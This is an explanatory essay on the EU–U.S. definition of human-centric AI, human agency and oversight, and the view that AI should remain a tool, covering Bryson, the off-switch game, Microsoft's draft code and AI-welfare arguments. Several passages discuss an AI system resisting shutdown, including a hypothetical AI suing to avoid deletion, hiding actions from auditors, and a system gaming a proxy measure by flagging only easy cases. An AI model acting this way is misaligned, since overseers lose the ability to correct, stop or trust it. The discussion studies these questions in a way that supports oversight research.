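# Human agency and the U.S.–EU definition of human-centric AI

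## What the definition says and where it came from

Human-centric AI, or human-centered AI, is an approach that treats artificial intelligence as a tool that serves people in a setting where they keep meaningful agency. Agency is the capacity to form one's own aims and act on them effectively. The European Commission built its AI strategy around the term in 2018. In 2023 a group of European and American experts agreed on a joint definition, which they rewrote in 2024. Their definition combines two ideas, that AI is a means to human ends and that people hold real power over what AI systems do. A system can satisfy the first without the second. For example, an automated benefits system might serve claimants well while giving them no say in how it treats them.

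The experts worked for the EU–U.S. Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum where policymakers from both sides coordinate on trade and technology. Their task came from the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (December 2022). In it, the two sides promised three expert groups, one each for terminology, standards and tools, and existing and emerging risks. They also conceded that they might differ over regulation, for instance over who should be responsible for assessing risks and how much to leave to voluntary measures. They could work on a shared vocabulary without settling those differences.

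### The two editions

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's terminology group published its first list, the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2023 for the council's fourth ministerial meeting. It has 65 terms in five clusters. The experts chose terms that seemed essential to a risk-based approach to AI and likely to advance cooperation. For each term, their table has room for an EU definition, a U.S. definition and an agreed text, with a source for each. They set aside another 41 terms because legislators or other institutions were still working on them. These included "risk" and "harm", although the roadmap had named both as terms to define. "Human-centric AI" got an entry even though it was not among the roadmap's examples. This may be because, as the experts wrote in their introduction, the two sides already agreed on a human-centric approach,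 and that approach was the reason for the terminology to centre well-being, human rights and democratic values.

Outside experts could then comment for four weeks in the autumn of 2023. They sent 34 contributions, which addressed 41 of the 65 terms. The group took the lack of comments on the other 24 as a sign of emerging consensus, though 34 contributions is a small sample for that conclusion. The second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* followed in April 2024, with 24 amended terms, including "human-centric AI", and 13 new ones. Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* reports that officials released it at the council's sixth meeting, in Leuven, Belgium. The new edition prints only new and amended entries, so the 2023 wording appears to stand for everything else.

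The 2023 definition takes five sentences and the 2024 one takes three. Side by side, the clauses run as follows.

| Clause | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An approach to AI, and then a kind of AI system | An approach to "the design, deployment and use of AI systems" |
| Priorities | "human ethical responsibility, dynamic qualities, understanding and meaning"; also "the empowerment of humans" | "enhancing human capabilities rather than replacing them" |
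| People's place | Systems "designed as components of socio-technical environments in which humans assume meaningful agency" | The same environments, but the approach "considers" AI systems to be components of them |
| AI as a means | "not designed as an end in itself, but as tools to serve people" | "tools to serve human beings" |
| Purpose | Human and environmental well-being, as the "ultimate aim" | Human and environmental well-being |
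| Rights, law, democracy, sustainability | Well-being "with respect for" them | Well-being "by promoting" them |

The clause on agency changed little between the 2023 and 2024 editions, apart from its verb. Under the 2023 wording, a human-centric system is designed for a setting where people have meaningful agency, so a system built without regard for that agency would not qualify. Under the 2024 wording, the approach considers AI systems to be parts of such settings, which could be read as taking the agency for granted. The experts probably didn't intend that, since the approach still covers design. But the 2024 wording gives no way to tell a system that leaves people with meaningful agency from one that doesn't, and neither edition explains "meaningful".

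The capabilities clause was added in 2024 and is weaker than it may look. The approach "prioritizes" enhancing capabilities but does not ban replacing them, and "them" refers to capabilities rather than people. A firm could lay off half of its translators, use AI to make the other half more capable, and argue that it had kept to the definition.

The 2024 edition dropped the phrase "not an end in itself". Perhaps this changed little, since a tool is a means by definition and the edition kept the word "tools", but the explicit denial is gone. The edition also dropped the word "ultimate", which had ranked well-being above every other purpose. The tool clause now describes an approach that people promote "with the aim" of developing AI systems as tools. This is an aspiration, whereas the 2023 text described how human-centric AI is designed.

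The change from "with respect for" in 2023 to "by promoting" in 2024 could matter more in practice. Respect for human rights limits what anyone may do in the name of well-being. If promoting rights is instead the means to well-being, the definition doesn't cover cases where the two conflict. Suppose an app makes its users healthier by steering their choices without telling them. A critic could object to this fairly directly under the 2023 wording, but less directly under the 2024 wording.

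Responsibility also dropped out. "Human ethical responsibility" headed the 2023 list of priorities, and no phrase in the 2024 definition replaces it.

### Where the words came from

The tool sentence comes from Europe. Its earliest known form is in draft ethics guidelines circulated in December 2018 by the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), a panel of advisers to the European Commission. The group wrote that developing and using AI "should not be seen as a means in itself", and gave the increase of human well-being as the goal. "Means" is presumably a mistake for "end", because the contrast makes no sense otherwise.

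In *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, a policy paper of 8 April 2019, the European Commission described AI as "not an end in itself, but a tool that has to serve people", and named human well-being as the ultimate aim. It presented this as the position of its April 2018 AI strategy and of the plan it had since drawn up with member states. Its reasons were partly commercial, as it expected ethical AI to win public acceptance and to give European companies an edge by establishing "a brand of human-centric, trustworthy AI".

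The phrase "not an end in itself" can be read modestly, to mean that nobody should build or adopt AI just for the sake of having it, or strongly, to mean that AI systems have no interests of their own that count. The 2018 draft favours the modest reading, because its subject is the development and use of AI, not the systems themselves. The strong reading has some support in the *Glossary of human-centric artificial intelligence* by Estévez Almenzar, Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2022), a list of 230 terms from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its entry on human-centric AI, taken from the expert group's guidelines, describes human beings as having "a unique and inalienable moral status".

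In the 2023 row for "human-centric AI" in the TTC's table, the EU column contains the Commission's 2019 sentence followed by the Joint Research Centre's entry. The TTC experts credited both to the EU expert group's guidelines. The U.S. column is empty. The agreed text is the TTC experts' "own definition", based on those guidelines and on *Data Ethics of Power*, a 2021 book by the data ethics scholar Gry Hasselbalch. They kept the sentence describing AI as a tool and added the environment to it. They left out the passage on moral status, so the joint definition does not address the moral standing of machines.

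Hasselbalch is one of six experts named in the second edition. Three of the others worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the U.S. agency that leads federal work on AI standards. The other two were Irina Orssich of the Commission and Andrea Renda of CEPS, a Brussels think tank. Hasselbalch and Renda also helped write the 2019 guidelines, according to the author list in the web address of the guidelines' entry on the book site Literal, *Building trust in human-centric AI*. The guidelines and the joint definition therefore overlap in people as well as wording.

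This is a U.S. definition in the sense that American government experts agreed to it and NIST published it, but it did not come from an American statute, agency or author. The empty cell is weak evidence on its own, because the U.S. column is also blank for "accessibility" and the EU column is blank for "resilience". A full cell would not have been an official American position either, since the experts filled the U.S. column from sources such as a Brookings Institution glossary and the website of the software company C3.ai. Two months earlier, NIST had taken a different approach to vocabulary in its own glossary of 511 terms. *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) states that the glossary's goal was not to declare one specific meaning for each term, and 218 of the terms have at least two definitions.

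The 2024 edition added a credit to Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist who argues that AI should remain a tool under human control. The first edition had listed his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI* only in its bibliography, among the EU references and with his name misspelled. The new clause on enhancing capabilities may have come from his work, but the experts didn't record which source they used for which clause, and the European Commission had already written in 2019 that AI applications should "enhance people's abilities, not replace them".

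The Commission's sentence also passed into European law. The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024, opens with recitals that explain its purpose. The sixth, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 6 Human-centric technology*, calls for AI to be "a human-centric technology" and to serve as "a tool for people", with human well-being as the ultimate aim. It also omits the words "not an end in itself", so two texts from spring 2024 that descend from the 2019 sentence lack its first half, and neither explains why.

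### Socio-technical systems

The definition places AI systems within "socio-technical environments", meaning the technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives that shape how it works in practice. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council defined the term in 2023, with separate U.S. and EU entries. The U.S. entry is one unsourced line, "how humans interact with technology within the broader societal context". The EU entry comes from Hasselbalch's book, which draws on historians and sociologists of technology such as Thomas Hughes and Wiebe Bijker. On this view, technology and society are always part of each other and nobody can understand one without the other, because social, political, economic and cultural factors make up the technology itself. The experts adopted the EU entry almost word for word and did not amend it in 2024.

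These two entries imply different places to look for agency. If people and technology are separate things that interact, one can look at the point of contact, such as whether a nurse can read and dismiss an alert from a monitoring system. If the technology is itself partly social, one also has to look at whether staffing levels give the nurse time to think about the alert, whether liability rules make it safe for her to dismiss it, and whether the purchasing contract lets the hospital change the threshold. Since the joint list uses the EU entry, "meaningful agency" should presumably cover all of this, which makes it a more demanding standard and a much harder one to check.

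### Agency and a working test for it

Neither edition defines "agency" or "well-being", the two terms on which the definition of human-centric AI most depends. They aren't among the 41 postponed terms either. Both editions define "autonomy", but only as a property of machines. The 2023 entry, from a U.S. Department of Defense document, describes autonomous systems as having "a degree of self-government".

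Philosophers usually start their accounts of agency with intentional action. On the account that Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson made standard in the mid-twentieth century, agents act for reasons, so their actions can be explained by what they wanted and believed. Even a clerk who clicks "approve" two hundred times an hour meets this standard with each click. Harry Frankfurt proposed a stricter standard for acting freely. He argued that people also have attitudes towards their own desires, and that they act freely when they endorse the desire that moves them.

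Psychologists are more interested in what people can bring about. Albert Bandura defined agency as the power to influence one's own functioning and circumstances by forming intentions, thinking ahead, regulating one's conduct and reflecting on it. He also described "proxy agency", in which people get what they want through someone else who has the means or the skill. This is often efficient, but people who rely on a proxy may not develop their own competence. Handing a task to an AI system seems to fit this description closely. In a separate line of laboratory research, researchers study the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something. People sometimes have this feeling when they controlled nothing.

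These accounts suggest a working test. People have meaningful agency over an AI system if they can set its aims, understand enough to judge what it does, change the outcome, and be held to account for the result. The test is not part of the TTC's text, and other versions would be reasonable. It includes accountability, which is a burden rather than a power like the other conditions, because this restores something the 2023 wording had and the 2024 wording lacked, and because a person who never has to answer for an outcome has less reason to use the powers she has. A person can meet some of the conditions and not others. The clerk with two hundred approvals an hour can change each outcome and will probably be blamed for a bad one, but he has no time to understand what he is approving and had no part in setting the aims.

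### Whose agency, and where in the loop

The definition refers only to "humans", which could mean at least four parties: the overseer, who supervises the system; the user, who works with it; the affected person, who is subject to its outputs; and the public, whose government uses it. In a benefits office with software that flags suspicious claims, the overseer is the official who monitors the software and can switch it off. The user is the caseworker who reads the flags, the affected person is the claimant, and the public includes everyone whose government now decides claims this way.

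Giving one party more agency can leave another with less. If caseworkers may override the software freely, they gain agency, but claimants may face decisions that are harder to predict or challenge. We also shouldn't expect every party to meet all four conditions. A claimant will rarely set the software's aims and shouldn't have to answer for its mistakes, so her agency depends mostly on whether she can understand a decision and get it changed. It makes more sense for the public to set the aims through legislation.

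European texts have tended to focus first on the user. The 2019 guidelines call for AI systems that support "the user's agency", in a passage that appears in *Human agency and oversight*, a page from PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on research ethics. The European Commission put the user's well-being at the centre of how a system should function, though it also advised developers to consult people whom the system might affect. The joint definition uses the word "humans", which is broader and vaguer than "user".

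Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. The joint list has no entry for human oversight. The closest is the 2024 entry on autonomy, in which the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council sorts systems into "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-out-of-the-loop", according to how much meaningful involvement people have. The Council doesn't define these labels, but in common usage a person in the loop approves each action, a person on the loop supervises and can step in, and a person out of the loop takes no part while the system operates.

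The Joint Research Centre had fuller definitions available. Estévez Almenzar and colleagues, following the Commission's expert group, define a human in the loop as someone who can intervene in every decision cycle, which they note is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". They also define a human in command, a category that the joint list omits. This person oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its social and economic effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it. The omission matters if AI is a means, because someone has to choose what a tool is for and be able to stop using it. A person can approve every action of a system without ever having had that choice. The labels also describe only a person's position in the process, so a human in the loop may still fail most of the working test.

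In 2019 the European Commission drew a practical rule from these distinctions. Other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. This approach permits leaving people out of the loop if the system meets those extra requirements. The joint list has no comparable rule.

### Legal standing

The joint list is not binding. In the first edition, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council (TTC) said it was not attempting "complete harmonisation or total alignment between the two legal systems", and accepted that each side might need different definitions for its own circumstances. The experts called the list preliminary. The 2019 guidelines behind it are also voluntary. Recital 6 is part of a binding law, but it helps courts interpret that law and imposes no duty of its own. A company can therefore describe a product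 as human-centric without having to show that it meets the TTC's definition.

The council expected the shared terms to feed into international technical standards, which companies and regulators would then use. This plan depends on both sides keeping the vocabulary, but neither is required to, and U.S. federal terminology changed in 2026.

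## The view that AI should remain a tool

Many who had no part in drafting the joint definition also hold that AI should remain a tool, including the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Joanna Bryson, Microsoft, and Pope Leo XIV. They don't all mean the same thing by this, and what the view requires of human oversight depends on which meaning they intend.

### Means, ends and persons

People value a means for what it brings about and an end for its own sake. Money is the standard example of a means, since people want it for what it will buy. Health is both, because most people enjoy being healthy and also need their health to work. So something can be a means without being only a means. The phrase "not an end in itself", which the 2024 edition dropped, ruled out AI being an end as well as a means.

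Immanuel Kant gave the distinction its moral weight in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He held that people must always treat humanity, in themselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because people can use one another as means without doing wrong. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, for example, but the driver has agreed to the job and can leave it. Kant's own example of a wrong is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he knows he won't. The lender would refuse if he knew this, so the borrower gets the money only by bypassing the lender's judgement. Kant contrasted things, which have a price and can be replaced by something of equal price, with persons, whose dignity means that nothing is equivalent to them.

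Kant's rule against treating people merely as means supports the tool view indirectly. A company that designs a feed to keep people scrolling so it can sell more advertising uses them merely as a means, at least if they would object to the design once they understood it. Insisting that the AI is the means is one way to prevent this. But the rule is about how to treat persons, and it doesn't show that AI systems are things. Kant based personhood on rational nature, roughly the capacity to set ends and act on principles, and he allowed that there could be rational beings who aren't human. Anyone who relies on him to call AI a mere tool therefore needs a further premise, that AI systems don't set their own ends in Kant's sense.

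### Three readings of the clause

"AI is a means" could mean that AI has no value apart from the benefits it brings, that people set the objectives AI systems pursue, or that people ought to keep AI subordinate to them, however capable it becomes.

Someone can accept one of these readings and reject another. A guide dog's trainer sets its objectives, but the dog's life matters apart from its usefulness, so the goals reading fits the dog and the value reading doesn't. The owners of a trading program may care only about its profits, while the program follows strategies they never chose and couldn't describe. In that case the value reading fits, but the goals reading is doubtful. And someone who thinks an AI system could one day have value of its own might still want people to keep the power to switch it off.

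If AI has value only through its benefits, there is no reason to run a system that brings no net benefit. Oversight then has to include a real option not to deploy. A hospital considering software to draft its discharge letters has that option if someone may refuse the purchase and the old procedure stays in working order long enough for doctors to go back to it. The hospital also needs a measure of well-being to know when to refuse. It could compare how well patients understand their letters, how many errors reach them and how much time doctors spend on the letters, with and without the software. Counting how often doctors use the software would not show whether it helps, since people can use a product heavily and be no better off.

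The goals reading requires control over objectives as well as the power to override single results. Suppose a benefits office buys software that its developer trained to minimise payments. Caseworkers who can reverse any flag will keep correcting the same bias and will probably miss some of it. If a ministry instead picks the objective but lets nobody reverse a flag, a claimant harmed by a mistake has to wait for the next version. Picking the objective is also difficult in practice, because developers usually train a system on something they can measure, such as the share of its flags that investigators confirm as fraud. The system may then improve on that measure by flagging only the easy cases, so someone has to check from time to time which objective it is actually pursuing.

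Subordination is the most demanding reading because it requires a guarantee that people will have both the ability and the legal right to shut a system down whenever they choose, even if it is working well and shutdown defeats its current task. A legal person can go to court, so an AI system with legal personhood might, through a lawyer, ask a judge to stop its owner from deleting it. People who hold this reading therefore usually oppose legal personhood for AI as well as technical resistance to shutdown. It is a separate factual question whether developers can give such a guarantee for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human input.

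### The case for building tools

Joanna Bryson's 2010 book chapter *Robots Should Be Slaves* contains the best-known argument that AI should remain a tool. She used "slave" to mean a servant that people own, and she thought owning a robot was acceptable only because a robot need not be a person. She later regretted the word because readers could not separate it from the history of human slavery.

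Bryson's argument starts from the fact that people design robots, and so decide, directly or indirectly, what goals a robot has and how it learns. A robot can mind being frustrated only if someone builds it to. Whether people owe a robot anything therefore depends on how they design it. Such obligations would take up people's limited time and attention, leaving less for each other. People may also start to blame the machine for harms that its maker or owner caused. Since a machine to which nobody owes anything can do the same work, Bryson concludes that makers should build that kind. She adds that they should keep a copy of a robot's memory somewhere else, so that nobody has to choose between rescuing the robot and rescuing a neighbour from a fire.

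In a later article, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018), Bryson accepts that society could make AI systems moral patients, meaning beings to whom others have duties, but argues that it shouldn't. Her position is stronger than the claim that machines can't be conscious, because it would hold even if they could. Its weak point is the assumption that makers know which features create obligations and can leave them out. That assumption fit most robots in 2010. Developers now train large AI models on huge amounts of human writing and discover many of the models' abilities only afterwards, so they have less choice over individual traits than Bryson supposed. Makers may also want to include such features, since a firm may sell more companion chatbots if the chatbots seem to have feelings.

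The worry about blame became a legal question in February 2017, when the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied that companies could use electronic persons to shed liability, because such a person would own only what its makers gave it and no court could punish it in a way that mattered to it. Supporters of the idea can point out that the law already treats companies as persons without requiring them to be conscious, and that a fund attached to each robot might pay victims faster than a lawsuit against a chain of suppliers. But a fund doesn't need personhood, just as governments can require insurance for cars without making cars persons. This seems to me a sufficient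 answer to the argument about compensation.

At least one company has come close to using the defence that Bryson feared. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of a passenger who had received wrong information about bereavement fares from Air Canada's chatbot. As the tribunal understood it, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

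Another argument, which doesn't depend on concerns about blame, is that developers may give a system the wrong objective, and being able to stop it limits the damage. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues, formalizes this argument. It models a machine that is trying to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The machine can act on a plan, switch itself off, or wait for the person to approve the plan or switch the machine off.

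Suppose the machine estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits for a person who always allows good plans and blocks bad ones, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so waiting is best. If the person judges correctly only with probability *p*, waiting is worth 10*p* − 4, which is more than acting at once only when *p* is above 0.6. If the machine is certain that the plan is good, waiting gains nothing. The case for an off switch is therefore strongest when the machine's objective is uncertain and the overseer is a good judge. The model also assumes a machine that aims to satisfy the person, which is part of what developers are trying to achieve.

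### High automation with high control

A critic might accept all this but still object that a tool is only as useful as the person operating it. If more automation always meant less control, people who insisted on control would have to give up most of what AI offers.

Engineers once thought of automation roughly as a trade-off with human control. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for the control of undersea vehicles, on which adding automation always means reducing human control. At the bottom a person does everything, and at the top the computer decides, acts and ignores the person.

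In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy* (2020) and his 2022 book, Ben Shneiderman puts computer automation and human control on separate axes instead of at opposite ends of one scale. Simple devices such as mousetraps and music boxes are low on both. An airbag is high on automation and low on control because a crash leaves no time for a decision. Playing the piano is high on control and low on automation, which pianists want because the point is to master the instrument. Shneiderman thinks designers should usually aim for high levels of both, as in a digital camera. The camera sets focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment, sees a preview and can discard the result.

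One of his examples is pain relief after surgery. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A machine that set doses using body sensors would add automation, but sensors don't measure how much pain a patient feels. Patients who could give themselves unlimited morphine would have plenty of control but might overdose. The patient-controlled pump combines automation and control. The patient presses a button for a small dose, and the pump then blocks further doses for a set time. A common setting allows one milligram of morphine every five to ten minutes. The pump also records each request, and staff can check the record and change the settings.

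Run through the working test for meaningful agency, the pump looks like this.

| Condition | Patient | Clinical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Set the aims | Decides when pain needs treatment, within limits | Choose the drug, the dose and the waiting time |
| Understand enough to judge | Feels whether the pain has eased, but can't judge the risk of overdose | Read the record of requests and watch the patient's breathing |
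| Change the outcome | Presses the button or doesn't | Can reprogram or stop the pump |
| Be held to account | Hardly at all | Answer for the prescription and the settings, while the manufacturer answers for faults |

Neither party meets all four conditions alone, but together they do. The patient's control also protects against overdose, because too much morphine makes people drowsy, and a drowsy patient stops pressing the button before the dose becomes dangerous. This protection fails if someone else presses the button, and in 2004 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned relatives and staff against doing so. It also fails if a nurse enters the wrong drug concentration, an error that has killed patients who had no way to notice it.

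Letting patients control their own opioid doses has modest benefits. In 2015, Ewan McNicol and colleagues reviewed 49 trials for the Cochrane Library that compared this approach with having staff give the doses. Patients with control reported pain about ten points lower on a 100-point scale and were more satisfied, but they also used somewhat more of the drug and had more itching.

How far this carries over to AI is less clear. Everyone agrees on what a pain pump is for, the patient can feel whether it has worked, and engineers can test its limits in advance. A person who asks an AI system for legal advice may be unable to tell whether it is good. Shneiderman's two axes are also less independent than they look. Automation replaced the photographer's control of focus but gave the photographer control of the picture. Whether this is a gain overall depends on whether the person cares about the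 automated step and can take back control of it. His framework does establish that designers have a choice, so a loss of control that comes with automation may be the fault of the design.

Shneiderman also objects to describing AI systems as teammates. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, lists him among critics who think the idea of human-AI "teaming" risks a loss of human oversight and control. Xu takes a middle position, in which an AI system is both a tool and a possible collaborator. He observes that only people could start an action with older machines, but AI systems can now do so too, for example in response to a user's behaviour or emotions. He would allow this as long as people keep the leading role and ultimate authority. Of the three readings, Xu keeps subordination and loosens the goals reading. The disagreement is partly about wording, but the wording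 could affect behaviour, since people may check a tool's work more carefully than a colleague's.

### Microsoft's draft rules

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, from September 2026, turns the tool view into rules for MAI models, the models Microsoft trains itself. It is the most detailed attempt by a large developer to specify what an AI tool may and may not do.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct describes its models as subordinate, aligned and contained, and expects a model to fail a task rather than break a rule, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Models must respect any attempt to interrupt, correct or shut them down. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that they may not hide their actions from human auditors or carry on working after their authorisation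 expires. Microsoft also calls its AI "not conscious" and rejects legal personhood, welfare and rights for models, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. By contrast, Anthropic, a rival developer, says in its constitution for its Claude models that it is "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude could have moral status.

Microsoft's rules bar models from initiating goals independently. The people who set the goals are ranked in a fixed order: Microsoft's code comes first, then the policies of the operator (the organisation that runs the model), then the user's instructions. Help Net Security adds that operators and users can customise a model's behaviour but can't override the core restrictions. This protects the public from users who want help with a weapon, but it also gives users the least say over the tool and Microsoft the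 most. A model could follow all these rules and still leave its user with little control over the model's goals.

Some provisions are meant to protect the user's agency. Microsoft wants its models to discourage excessive dependence and emotional attachment, and it has written test scenarios for this. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes one that checks whether a model declines to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for a user. Another checks whether a model that has to stop a file transfer avoids undoing finished work on its own initiative. But an adult who wants to hand over a decision is also exercising agency, so in the first scenario Microsoft in effect ranks the user's long-term capacity to decide above the user's present wish. Some people who value agency would disagree with that ranking.

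The draft is weakest on value. Infobae's *Microsoft comparte el Código de Conducta* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that humanist AI should support people and not replace them. This goes further than the joint definition, which refers only to replacing human capabilities. But Microsoft has no settled way to tell whether its models benefit people. InfoCom reports that the company lists 15 behaviours to test, including support for human autonomy, but concedes that finding suitable measures of human well-being is still an open problem. Microsoft has also asked the public whether "human flourishing" is concrete enough to evaluate. Until this is settled, it can test whether a model obeys but not whether the model is worth having, which is what matters on the value reading.

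On the option not to deploy, NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Executive Vows To Halt AI Work If It Imperils Humanity* covers a December 2025 interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, promised that the company would not continue developing a system that could "run away from us". He was promising to stop if control fails. A company that held the value reading strictly would also promise to stop if a controllable system didn't benefit people.

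Microsoft had not trained any model on the draft when it published it, so none of this is evidence about how models behave. The company invited comments for six weeks and plans to use a revised version from 2027. It has accepted that the rules may make its models less capable and less autonomous, and it is hard to predict how much of this its customers will tolerate.

### The pope's argument from responsibility

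Pope Leo XIV has made AI a priority of his papacy and devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to making the technology serve human dignity. On 30 October 2026 he told AI researchers at a Vatican meeting that "machines are tools, not persons".

Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* quotes two reasons the pope gave. The first is that AI systems have no body, undergo no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain. The second is that giving them rights or legal personhood would risk "obscuring human responsibility" and leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". This reason, which is close to Bryson's argument about blame, doesn't depend on the first, so someone unsure whether machines can feel anything might still accept it. *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, an article in the pro-pope newsletter Letters from Leo, explains the legal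 worry that a company could blame its model if the model had rights.

The pope's account of oversight is broader than Microsoft's. He began by asking what purpose the technology should serve, and he said that people have a responsibility to guide and change AI's applications and, when necessary, to reject them. He therefore treats the option not to deploy as a duty in some cases. He also said that decisions affecting human life, freedom and the use of force must stay under oversight that is "effective, informed and responsible". These adjectives match three conditions of the working test fairly well: changing the outcome, understanding enough to judge, and being held to account.

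The pope said the principles are already known and the most urgent task is to find international institutions that will put them into practice, according to Mint's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race*. He wanted independent oversight, a way for people to challenge decisions about AI, and remedies for harm. He was asking for rules that bind companies such as Microsoft, whose own code sets rules for models.

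In June 2025, Pope Leo XIV described AI as "above all else a tool" and added that tools take much of their ethical force from their users' intentions, according to National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV on AI*. Many scholars of technology deny that tools are as neutral as this may suggest. In October 2026 he shifted his emphasis slightly toward the people who create AI systems, which fits better with his demand for institutions that can hold them accountable.

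### Does "human-centric" leave out animals?

Peter Singer, the philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, and Yip Fai Tse object to the word "human" in human-centric AI. In *AI Ethics: The Case for Including Animals* (2022), they argue that AI already affects many animals and that ethical guidelines for AI mostly ignore this. Farmers use cameras and sensors to manage pigs and poultry, self-driving cars can hit animals on the road, and language models learn common prejudices about animals from their training text. Singer and Tse argue that an animal's suffering matters as much as similar suffering in a human, so an ethics that considers only human interests leaves out most of the beings AI affects.

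The joint definition names environmental well-being alongside human well-being, but concern for the environment usually means concern for species, ecosystems and the climate, all of which can conflict with the interests of individual animals. For example, software for a poultry farm might cut feed and emissions per egg and let the farmer keep more hens in the same barn. Eggs would become cheaper and each one would do less damage to the climate, so human and environmental well-being would both improve, but the hens would be worse off.

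A better reply distinguishes who controls AI from who benefits from it. "Human-centric" could mean that people are in charge, and people can use AI for the good of animals, for example to detect lameness in cows. Singer and Tse would have little reason to object to such control. But the 2024 text describes AI systems as tools "to serve human beings", so under its wording animals benefit only if people want them to. The experts could have included animal welfare and remained consistent with EU law. Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union recognises animals as sentient beings and requires the EU and its member states to pay full regard to their welfare in several fields, including research and technological development.

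The objection changes the value reading by widening the group whose benefit gives AI its value. AI is still a means on this account. The objection doesn't affect the other two readings, because nobody is proposing that animals should set a system's objectives or control its off switch.

### Could AI systems have interests of their own?

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and eight co-authors, raises a more direct challenge. It argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will have morally significant interests in the near future, for two reasons. First, several scientific theories tie consciousness to ways of processing information, such as a "global workspace" that makes information available to many parts of a system at once, and developers may build systems that work like this. Second, developers are trying to build systems that plan, reflect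 on their goals and act on them, and some philosophers think that rich enough agency gives a being interests even without consciousness. This kind of agency comes close to Kant's own standard for a person.

Long, Sebo and their colleagues warn that people might neglect a being that matters or give scarce care to one that doesn't. They don't claim that any present system is conscious, but they ask companies to acknowledge the question, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies.

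Microsoft, like the pope, rejects the premise that AI is conscious. The science doesn't support so confident a denial, and Microsoft itself concedes that the science of AI consciousness is unsettled, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Microsoft also argues against building models that imitate consciousness because the imitation makes them harder to control. That reason holds whatever the science finds, but it concerns how models should appear and doesn't settle whether they are conscious.

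Bryson accepts that AI systems could matter morally and argues that people shouldn't build ones that do. But customers want memory, planning and self-correction from AI, and these may be among the features that matter morally. Developers who avoided them would make somewhat less useful products, and their competitors might not do the same.

A third answer is to give up the value reading but keep the power to switch systems off. Uncertainty about a system's objective is a reason to keep an off switch whether or not the system has interests, much as a state may quarantine a traveller whose rights it fully accepts. This works up to a point, but in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Long, Sebo and Toni Sims argue that safety and welfare do conflict. Developers keep AI systems safe by confining them, watching them and altering their values, and doing those things to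 a being with interests would require a strong justification.

The objection therefore counts directly against the value reading. It also weakens the part of the subordination reading that rules out rights and personhood in advance, though it weakens the part about shutdown less. Even the goals reading is open to some challenge. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), argue that it would be wrong to create a being with human-like moral status and design it to want only to serve. Steve Petersen has argued the opposite, that a being that truly enjoys its service is not wronged.

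Some precautions cost little and don't require anyone to settle the dispute. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Its staff can still shut a model down, but doing so no longer destroys it. Bryson recommended a similar measure for robots, which was to keep copies of their memories.

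## The view that an accountable person must be in control

The tool view requires that people be able to stop an AI system, but it doesn't specify who should have that power or what that person needs to know. Philosophers of technology, military lawyers and European legislators have worked on those questions for years. Many hold that people keep their agency if, behind each important decision, there is an identifiable, competent person who can understand what the system is doing, override it and answer for the result.

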